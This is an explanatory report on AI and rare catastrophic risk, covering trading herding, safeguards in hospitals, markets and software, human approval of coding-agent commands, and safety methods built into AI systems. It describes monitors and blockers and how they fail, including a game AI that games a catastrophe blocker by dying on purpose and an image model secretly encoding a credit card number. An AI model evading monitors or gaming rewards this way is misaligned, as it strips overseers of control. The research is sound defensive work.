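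The 94 survivors traded for a combined 5,640 months without a loss. Applying the rule of three to those months puts the monthly risk of ruin below about 1 in 1,900, but the true risk is 1 in 80. The estimate is wrong because the data leave out the traders who lost everything. Adding more survivors would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

Putting the failed traders back into the data would help if they had failed at different times, but a market crash could ruin all 200 at once. If the risk of a crash is 1 in 80 each month, there is about a 47% chance of no crash in five years. In that case, even a complete record would contain nothing but profits, and the AI could discover the danger only by examining what the traders had promised to pay.

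### Would AI traders behave more alike?

Firms already use established AI techniques to tune trading algorithms, but autonomous AI trading did not yet appear widespread in April 2025, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*. The Bank's main concern was that firms relying on the same few models or datasets could take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. It also warned that a shared flaw could lead many lenders to misjudge the same risk, and that an AI might learn to profit from market stress and then help to cause it.

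The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, raised a similar concern about shared models in 2024. But the Bank of England also said that AI could help firms manage risk well enough to avoid forced sales, and the FSB has noted that more personalized investment products might make investors behave less alike. Regulators have little direct evidence from markets yet, so these assessments describe what could happen. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Bank warned of other AI-related threats, including a possible stock market bubble, cyberattacks and the debts of AI companies.

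In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) studied herding, one way that AI traders could become alike. Traders herd when they ignore their own information to follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee took a 2009 experiment that had tested 32 finance professionals and repeated it with four language models.

In the experiment, traders buy or sell an asset whose price starts at 50. If there has been news, the asset is worth either 0 or 100. Informed traders receive a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and they can see what earlier traders did. In the version shown below, there may or may not have been news. Traders who get a signal know there has been news, but the computer sets the price without that information, so the price adjusts too slowly and following the crowd can be profitable.

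| Decision | Human professionals | Language models | Language models told how to maximize profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Followed the crowd whatever the signal | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Went against the crowd whatever the signal | 2.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Did not trade whatever the signal | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |

Without extra guidance, the models never herded, but this was partly because they ignored useful information. In one case, most earlier traders had bought and the price had reached 62. Given those trades, the asset was worth 83 on average even if the next trader's signal was bad, so buying was the right choice. The model considered only its own signal, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell.

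When given guidance on maximizing profit, the models herded in nearly half of their decisions, and their average profit was about four times higher. Hansen and Lee regard the guidance as a stand-in for the adjustments that financial firms would probably make before using such models. If they are right, competition would push firms toward the version that herds. This kind of herding can help prices reflect information sooner, but it can also make prices more volatile and forced sales worse.

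Traders can also move together without herding if they all rely on the same signal. In the experiment, each trader received a separately drawn signal. If ten traders follow ten independent signals that are each right 70% of the time, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 6 in a million. If all ten get the same signal from one shared model, the chance is 30%. Hansen and Lee did not study shared models or collusion, so their results do not address the Bank's main concern. The models they used date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may take more account of other traders.

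The type of AI matters too. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. AI investors trained by trial and error coordinated well, but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language models behaved in systematically different ways. A market with several kinds of AI might therefore behave less uniformly than one where every firm uses the same kind.

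Language models can also share habits learned from people. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals 98.5% of the time. When the colors were reversed, the models did so only 50.8% of the time, and in another 25% of decisions they bought on bad news and sold on good. If many firms relied on one such model, they could all make the same wrong trade at once.

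## Which safeguards around the actor have worked?

A bank can guard against a mistaken trade by having its software reject any order above a certain size. The limit works the same way whether a person or an AI places the order, and the bank doesn't have to predict the mistake. Hospitals, laboratories, exchanges and software companies have long used safeguards that don't depend on who is acting, so there is some evidence about which work.

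Little of that evidence comes from randomized trials. More comes from before-and-after studies, where some other change may have caused the effect attributed to the safeguard. For several common safeguards, the main support is still the judgment of engineers and regulators.

### Safer needles and enclosed workbenches

An ordinary needle stays exposed after use, and a slip can infect the nurse with hepatitis or HIV. Safer designs retract the needle or cover it with a shield, and the US Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act of 2000 required employers to provide them. Injuries had been rising before the law, but the rate fell by about 38% in 2001 and stayed well below its earlier level through 2005. The figures cover 23,908 injuries in 85 hospitals, according to ISHN's *Needlestick safety act dramatically decreased sharps injuries*.

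This is a before-and-after result, and hospitals had other reasons to improve. Federal rules had required safer practices since 1991, and inspectors issued more citations around the time the law took effect. Operating rooms offer a useful comparison because the law covered them too, but its requirement for safer devices had received little attention there. Jagger, Berguer and colleagues, in *Increase in Sharps Injuries in Surgical Settings Versus Nonsurgical Settings*, studied 31,324 injuries between 1993 and 2006 and found that injuries in surgery rose after the law, while those elsewhere in hospitals fell. If publicity or a change in reporting had caused the drop, injuries in surgery would probably have fallen as well.

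Other evidence is less consistent. *Circumstances of Percutaneous Sharps Injuries in German Healthcare Workers* describes the research on safer needles as ranging from low-quality and inconsistent to moderate-quality. The better evidence covers blood draws and injections into a vein. *Time Trends of Percutaneous Injuries in Hospital Nurses* followed an Italian hospital that introduced safer devices gradually. Injuries among day-shift nurses fell by about 21% a year from 2007 to 2016. Injuries among night-shift nurses fell almost as fast until 2012, then rose by about 13% a year. By 2016 the night shift had far more young and inexperienced nurses than the day shift, which may explain the rise.

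Safer needles make a nurse's routine less dangerous while leaving it almost unchanged. A machine that copied nurses' movements exactly, including their slips, would therefore injure fewer people with a retracting needle than with an ordinary one.

The evidence for biosafety cabinets is more indirect. A biosafety cabinet is a partly enclosed workbench that draws air in at the front and filters it before releasing it, to protect the worker and the room from germs. Engineers test the airflow and filters, and can release harmless particles inside to see whether any escape. These tests show that a cabinet in good order works as designed, but they don't measure how many infections cabinets prevent in daily use, when a quick arm movement can disturb the air. Experts have to estimate that using their judgment. A cabinet also doesn't stop germs that escape by another route, such as the damaged drains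 at Pirbright.

### Releasing changes in stages

Software companies can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending each update to a small share of machines first, and to more only if those machines keep working. With automatic rollback, a monitoring program restores the previous version as soon as crashes or errors rise above a set level, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of machines first and waited, the file would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of more than 8.5 million. Much of the public evidence for staged release consists of cases like this one and engineers' judgment. Large software companies could measure the effect of staged release from their own records, but competitors and regulators couldn't check the results.

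A staged release catches a fault only if the fault shows up before the release is complete. CrowdStrike released its sensor program in stages, but a miscount in the program stayed harmless for months. Staged releases can also miss rare faults. If a company tries a new version of an AI on 1% of a fleet that performs a million jobs a day, and the new version causes a disaster once in a million jobs, the trial will take 100 days on average to produce one.

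Rollback works only if the previous version is safe to run. At Knight Capital it was not, and removing the new code made the losses worse. Rollback may also come too late for machines that have already crashed, as it did when CrowdStrike withdrew its file.

### Halting a market

US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close, and again if it falls 13%. A 7% fall triggered a halt on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the index did not fall 13% on any of those days. The pauses may have given buyers time to return, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

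A halt may also speed up the selling it is meant to stop, because traders who fear being unable to sell later have a reason to sell as prices approach the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the second time, the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule.

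Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so this episode does not prove that the rule made things worse. But its thresholds were close together. After the first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points closed the market for the day, while in the US it takes a further fall of six points to trigger the next pause.

How much a trading pause helps also depends on what traders do during it. A person can use a 15-minute pause to call colleagues and read the news. Copies of one AI model would probably repeat their earlier decision when trading resumed, unless they had received new information.

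### Citigroup's mistaken order

Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule has required US brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and to reject any that exceed preset limits or look like errors. The rule is based on regulators' judgment, and it works only if firms build the limits properly. The rule applied to Knight Capital in 2012, but the firm had not connected its limit to the software sending the orders.

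A mistake at Citigroup in London allows a comparison of limits and warnings on the same order. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which impose similar requirements, investigated it. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares on May 2, 2022 typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

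The trader checked the size of the order, but a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that 65 of them were hard blocks, which no trader could override, and the rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss and did, all at once. The warning that should have shown the total value of the basket showed only that market data were missing.

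| Control | Who could override it | Value it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on the order for each stock | No trader | $248 billion |
| 646 soft warnings | The trader, with one click | None |
| Final confirmation showing a total of $196 billion | The trader, with one click | None |
| Rejections for closed markets and missing data | No trader | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | A monitoring desk | $163 billion |

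Roughly 15 minutes after entering the order, the trader noticed the error and canceled the remaining sales, worth about $25 billion. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a European share index had fallen by just over 4%. The company lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order, and the prompts that relied on the trader's attention stopped none of it. But the automatic controls had gaps. The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket until 11 days after the accident, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA says such a limit would have canceled the whole order. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile,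 and nobody reviewed the change until after the accident.

The staff assigned to watch for such errors did no better than the trader. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. While the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and read the newswires to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader canceled the order.

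An AI that learned from this trading desk might well have learned to dismiss the warnings, because that was the quickest way to get an order through. A hard limit on the basket would have stopped the order whether the trader or the AI entered it.

### Surgical checklists

A surgical checklist prompts the team to stop and confirm basic points together. The World Health Organization (WHO) tested a 19-item version in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reported that deaths fell by almost half, and hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) examined what happened after nearly every hospital in the province began using one.

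| | WHO study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or procedures before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, a range that includes a modest benefit but not one as large as the WHO study found. Both are before-and-after studies, but the Ontario study is far larger, and it measured what happens in ordinary practice, where few hospitals have researchers watching.

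One explanation is that Ontario's teams completed the checklist without having the conversation it was meant to prompt. Almost all of the province's large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, thought such figures were unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Critics also thought Urbach and colleagues had measured the results too soon, starting only three months after each hospital introduced its checklist.

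Results from elsewhere are also mixed. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study in Scotland, where a national safety program that included the checklist coincided with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery. Patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement, which makes a general improvement in hospitals a less likely explanation, but the comparison cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the program. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies that include randomized trials from India and Norway, found that the benefits did not appear consistently.

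An AI trained on Ontario's records would learn to complete the checklist nearly every time. It might also learn to stop an operation when an answer was wrong, depending on how often the records showed a team doing so.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a high-risk medicine before the first nurse gives it. A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found 13 studies of the practice. Three were high-quality, and only one of those showed fewer errors. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with a double check and 2.98 with a single check, or about one fewer error for every 1,160 medicines.

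A second nurse who independently caught nine errors in ten would cut errors by 90%, but the older comparison found that double-checking cut them by only about 29%. A large observational study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), suggests why. Researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in hospital. Most carried out the required checks, but the second nurse seldom worked independently. Often the first nurse had already shared the answer, so the second was likely to repeat any mistake in it. Checks done this way were no better than a single nurse checking alone.

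When nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to, errors were less common and less serious. Nurses may check more carefully when the check is voluntary. But nurses who choose to double-check may also be more careful in general, or have more time, and an observational study cannot separate these explanations.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit, argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should keep independent double checks but use them judiciously. This is expert judgment, and it is compatible with the evidence, because most of the studies did not establish whether the checks were independent. Using checks sparingly also makes sense given why nurses skip them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the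 risk is low. Nurses can naturally form that belief when nearly every check finds nothing wrong.

Electronic medication systems may also help. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* found two high-quality Australian studies in which these systems modestly reduced errors compared with paper.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents ask a person's permission before they run a command or change a file. This is also a double check, but the person may see hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of its coding agent stop paying close attention to what they approve.

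Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point told the agent to stop asking, at least for some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests entirely.

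Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which judges each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

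The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. The two checks together would therefore have caught 89.6% of the commands, hardly more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was announcing that the classifier would replace most approval requests, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

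The experiment used clearly dangerous commands. A command that looks routine, like the one that took down Facebook's backbone, would probably get past more people and perhaps past the classifier too. A classifier that lets through 11% of dangerous commands makes accidents about nine times rarer, but the fleet in the earlier example needed them to be 2,920 times rarer.

People look more closely at some requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans. Many of those rejections may reflect design preferences rather than concerns about danger, but they show that people are still reading. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Asking them about a few important decisions instead of every command would probably make that review more effective, although the experiment did not test this.

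### Official guidance for industrial control

On December 3, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment such as power plants, dams and water treatment works. The guidance says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It says language models will probably be used mainly on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machinery.

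Before adding AI at all, operators should consider whether an established technology would do the job. If they go ahead, the guidance asks them to:

- test the AI away from live equipment first, then on more realistic test systems, and only then in production;
- limit the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision;
- set thresholds at which the system returns to ordinary automation or manual control;
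- keep staff practiced at running the plant without the AI;
- send data out of the plant's network to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent connection back in.

The guidance is voluntary and based on expert judgment. Several of its recommendations resemble safeguards that have a limited track record elsewhere. Testing in steps is similar to staged release, and a threshold that returns control to a simpler system is similar to the automatic suspensions that stopped much of Citigroup's order. The guidance also warns that AI can add complexity and tighten the coupling between actions, the two properties that Perrow blamed for normal accidents.

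CISA's reliance on human oversight is harder to defend given the evidence on checklists, double checks and approval requests. CISA recognizes part of the problem, warning that false alarms distract operators, that people can come to rely on the AI too much, and that trouble can escalate before anyone notices. It also tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a monitor catches every dangerous job but also raises a false alarm on 1 safe job in 100. If 1 job in 10,000 is dangerous, operators will see about 100 false alarms for every true one, and they may dismiss the true one as quickly as the trader in London did.

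Some decisions also leave no time for human review. In the Iberian blackout, 24 seconds passed between the first recorded loss of generation and the loss of the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. Nobody could have reviewed an AI's proposed response in that time, so only limits and automatic controls that engineers had set beforehand could have provided protection.

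## Which safeguards can be built into the AI system?

An AI that copies engineers could stop and ask one of them whenever it isn't sure what they would do. Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a precise method in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Other researchers have trained a second program to block dangerous actions, or written software that checks each action against explicit rules before the AI takes it.

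### An imitator that asks for help

The cautious imitator keeps a list of models of the demonstrator, ranked by weight, where each weight reflects how well the model has predicted the demonstrator so far. A model stays on the list if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model on the list gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

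Suppose the network AI has two models of the engineer it copies, with equal weight at the start.

| First step of the job | Model A | Model B | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check spare capacity | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Look for other work scheduled that day | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Go straight to the shutdown | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask the engineer | – | – | 10% |

An imitator that averaged the two models would go straight to the shutdown in 5% of jobs, even if the engineer never does. The cautious imitator never takes that step on its own. It asks the engineer in one job out of ten, and the answers gradually show which model is right. If B is right and α is 1/1,000, model A drops off the list after about 65 answers, or 650 jobs, and the imitator stops asking.

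In a toy test, an imitator with about half a million candidate models chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations that clients needed, and no client quit. The correct model of the demonstrator was always among the candidates, which made the task easier in an important way.

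### What the guarantee covers

As long as the correct model stays on the list, the imitator cannot take any action on its own more often than the engineer would. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of the correct model ever dropping off the list is at most α divided by the model's starting weight. If that weight is 1/1,000 and α is 1 in 100,000, the chance is at most 1%.

Asking for help raises the probabilities slightly. If B is right, the AI looks for other work on its own in 20% of jobs, and in another 2% because the engineer chooses it when asked. If the AI asks with probability θ, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it is for the engineer. These factors multiply over a series of decisions, so over 100 decisions with θ = 0.1, some sequence of events could be up to 1.1¹⁰⁰ (about 14,000) times as likely as it is for the engineer.

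The proof shows that questions become rarer, which limits this growth. The sum of θ³ over an endless series of decisions is finite on average, but the imitator might still never stop asking. If θ fell as 1/√*n*, for example, it would ask about 2,000 times in its first million decisions and keep asking after that.

An event therefore stays unlikely under the imitator if it is unlikely enough under the demonstrator, provided that actions have the same effect whoever takes them. But the probability under the demonstrator must be extremely low. In an easy case with two possible actions, 100 decisions, α = 0.1 and a correct model that starts with half the weight, the paper's formula gives no useful limit unless the engineer would cause the event less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. The theorem shows that safe imitation is possible in principle when mistakes cannot be undone, but a company could not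 use it to quantify the risk of a one-in-a-million outage.

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues proposed using the cautious imitator as the base policy for an AI that also learns from reward, to avoid the failure of ordinary KL penalties. Because the imitator's probabilities are never higher than the engineer's, a limit on the AI's divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on its divergence from the engineer. But the AI may find no action within the limit and have to wait for help.

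### Attempts at a practical version

The same paper says that nobody yet knew a practical way to approximate the method. In its broadest form, the theory compares every possible computer program. A language model is a single network that makes a single set of predictions, with no weighted list of alternatives. Developers could train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the plausible explanations of the demonstrator's behavior. Networks trained on the same records may make the same mistake, and then they would not disagree and the AI would not ask for help.

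Researchers have since developed the theory of asking for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general a learner either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that a learner could master when mistakes were harmless, the learner can also master it safely when mistakes are catastrophic, while asking less and less often. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that under certain conditions a learner can also earn high rewards and become self-sufficient even though some mistakes are permanent, partly by applying what it learns in one situation to similar ones. It would be hard to check whether a real engineer's judgment meets the conditions of these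 theorems.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a method close to the cautious imitator to a real image model. The method picks one of several models at random, draws an answer from it, and compares the probabilities that all the models give that answer. It then returns the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities divided by the average of them all. With three models and *s* = 2, an answer with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 12% passes 94% of the time, while one with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 50% passes 0.6% of the time.

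If *R* answers in a row fail, the program returns nothing. The chance of a harmful answer is at most *R* times the average chance for the *s* safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are. When *s* and *R* are both 1, the program returns each answer with the lowest probability that any model gives it, which is the cautious imitator's rule.

In one test, one of three image sources secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. The program returned an ordinary picture for all 30 prompts with *R* = 4, but returned nothing for 37% of them with *R* = 1. The test was easy, because the two ordinary sources were the same model and the third gave every picture except its own a probability of zero. Kalai and colleagues call it a sanity check, and warn that even harmless language models may agree so little on long answers that the program would rarely return one.

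### When everyone takes the dangerous action

The cautious imitator asks for help when it is unsure what people would do, not when it is unsure what will happen. Cohen and colleagues say their method could prevent a capable AI from doing something that the demonstrators never attempt. But engineers do issue commands like the one that took down Facebook's backbone. If every model on the list assigns such a command a probability of at least 95%, the imitator issues it at least 95% of the time. Asking more often would not help, because the engineer would usually choose the command too.

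More records of routine work would not solve this. They would make the models agree more closely, so the AI would ask about the command even less often.

Consensus sampling has the same limitation. If even the safest models would cause an outage once in 10,000 answers, then *R* = 4 allows up to four outages in 10,000. To avoid an ordinary but dangerous action, an AI needs information about the harm that action can do.

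### A blocker trained on human interventions

That information can come from a person who watches the AI. In *Trial without Error* (2017), an early experiment, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues watched a game-playing AI for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. They then trained a classifier, called the blocker, to imitate their decisions, and it took over from them. They chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe, since nothing in a video game is really catastrophic.

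| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the final blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 1 per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without oversight |

Without oversight, the AI caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also worked on other AIs, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

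Penalties alone worked less well. An AI that lost points for catastrophes but could still cause them never stopped causing them. In Pong, it periodically forgot how bad they were and had to cause another to relearn this.

In Road Runner, a player who dies at the right moment can repeat the first level and earn more points than on the second. An early blocker prevented most deaths at first. After 16 million frames, the AI learned to wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it, and deaths rose to about 20 per 10,000 frames. That position looked unlike the blocker's training examples, which is probably why the blocker missed it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

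Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human labor the method needs. For Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, one observation in 166 showed a catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 catastrophes to learn from:

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

Once the AI had learned to avoid most catastrophes, they appeared in only about one observation in 100,000. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days of nonstop watching. At one in a million, it would take three years.

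Modern classifiers may need far fewer examples, but a person still has to recognize the danger. The researchers chose catastrophes that anyone could see coming and prevent at the last moment, but an engineer watching someone type the Facebook command would have had no reason to block it.

### Checking actions against explicit rules

If designers can state what is dangerous, a program can check every action without learning from examples of disasters. Geiger and Straehle built such a safety layer for an AI that imitates drivers. The layer classifies an action as safe only if the car could still avoid a collision afterward, for example by making an emergency stop, even if the other cars made the worst moves assumed possible. When the imitator proposes an unsafe action, the layer replaces it with the nearest action it has found to be safe. If it finds none, the car carries out the escape maneuver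 it had already prepared.

The experiment used about 1,500 recorded car journeys along a stretch of highway. Imitators without the safety layer crashed or left the road in 11% to 22% of test runs, even when their training included a penalty for collisions, while those with the layer did so in none. The cars with the layer strayed about a quarter to a third further from the human driver's path than plain imitators did. The method also works when the human drivers are unsafe, so it can rule out dangerous actions that people often take.

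The test conditions were favorable. Other cars replayed their recorded movements, and the researchers removed cars once they were behind the AI's car and excluded runs that began in an unsafe position. Even 1,500 runs without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about 1 in 500. Confidence about rarer crashes has to come from the mathematical proof, which assumes that other drivers stay within set limits on speed and acceleration. The published version is practical only when the AI controls a few quantities, here forward and sideways acceleration.

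Laboratories already have many safety rules, but most are in manuals written for people. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate each rule into a form that a program can check. Each translated rule lists the substances involved, the actions it covers and the response to a violation. When a robot is about to pour something, the program checks the action against the contents of each container, then allows, changes or blocks it. The researchers tested these checks on 70 hazardous and 30 safe scripted scenarios.

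| Source of the checks | Hazards caught, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| No safety checks | 7 |
| Simple text matching | 34 |
| LabGuard's translation | 41 |
| Correct translations, labeled by people | 54 |

Of the 29 hazards that LabGuard missed, 16 got past even the correctly translated rules because LabGuard had no suitable type of check for them. For example, it could not track the heat from a chemical reaction. Catching these 16 hazards would have required new kinds of rules.

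Yang and colleagues also report that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% when an improved language model replaced an untuned one for translating the rules. The robots had checks in place in both cases, so these figures don't measure the effect of adding checks. A pouring task designed to go wrong allows a fairer comparison. In that task, the full system reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt, and limits on the robot's movement alone reduced them to 0.9.

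All these tests took place in simulation, where the program had a complete record of what each container held. A real robot would depend on labels and sensors that can be wrong. Yang and colleagues say their results do not establish safety in a real laboratory.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a design for an entire automated laboratory. Before each operation, the software would reserve the equipment, simulate the operation and test the simulated result against the laboratory's limits. It would act only after these steps, then confirm that the real result matched.

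The design also uses control barrier functions, which restrict how quickly equipment can approach a limit. Suppose a heater must stay below 80°C, and each minute its temperature may rise by at most a tenth of the remaining gap. At 60°C it may rise by 2 degrees a minute, but at 79°C by only 0.1. If the AI requests a faster rise, the controller adjusts the request only as much as needed to satisfy the rule.

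The evidence for this design is weaker than for the two systems with measured test results. *Safe-SDL* relies mainly on examples from other systems and on benchmarks in which language models overlook laboratory hazards. Those benchmarks show that protection is needed, but they don't measure how well this design would provide it. In one case study, a simulation predicts that adding a catalyst all at once would overheat a reactor, so the AI adds it slowly instead. But a simulation can catch only the problems it models, and one that assumed the disinfectant worked would have predicted that every cleaning at the Lanzhou factory was safe.

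### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

An AI could also compare the losses that different actions might cause, with particular attention to the largest. One measure for this is conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. For example, the earlier maintenance command causes a $1 billion outage once in 10,000 uses, while a hypothetical slower method always costs $200,000 in extra labor.

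| Method | Average loss | Average loss in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance command | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Slower method | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Out of 10,000 uses of the command, the worst 1% is 100 uses, one of which costs $1 billion. An AI that minimizes the average loss chooses the command, but one that minimizes the loss in the worst 1% of cases chooses the slower method, even if every engineer used the command.

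Geiger and Straehle mention imitation methods that limit the risk of unusually large losses, but these losses come from imitating badly, so an accurate copy of a dangerous routine would score well.

To use conditional value at risk against rare disasters, the AI has to estimate the tail of the loss distribution, and ordinary records often don't contain enough information for that. Suppose it has records of 1,000 uses of the command. There is about a 90% chance that none of them caused an outage, in which case the estimated loss in the worst 1% of cases is zero. If one use did cause an outage, the average loss over the worst ten uses is $100 million, which is ten times the true figure. More outages would raise the estimate further, so no set of 1,000 records can give the right answer.

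When losses are heavy-tailed, the estimate depends on events larger than any in the records. In the earlier power-law example, the worst 1% of accidents cost about $1 billion on average if no loss can exceed $1 trillion, but about $560 million if the limit is $10 billion. If a company has had 100 accidents, there is about a 99% chance that none cost more than $10 billion, so its records would not show which limit is right.

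People's caution may indicate losses that are missing from the records, but only where people know about the danger. Developers can also add simulated disasters, and the estimate will then cover the causes they thought to simulate.
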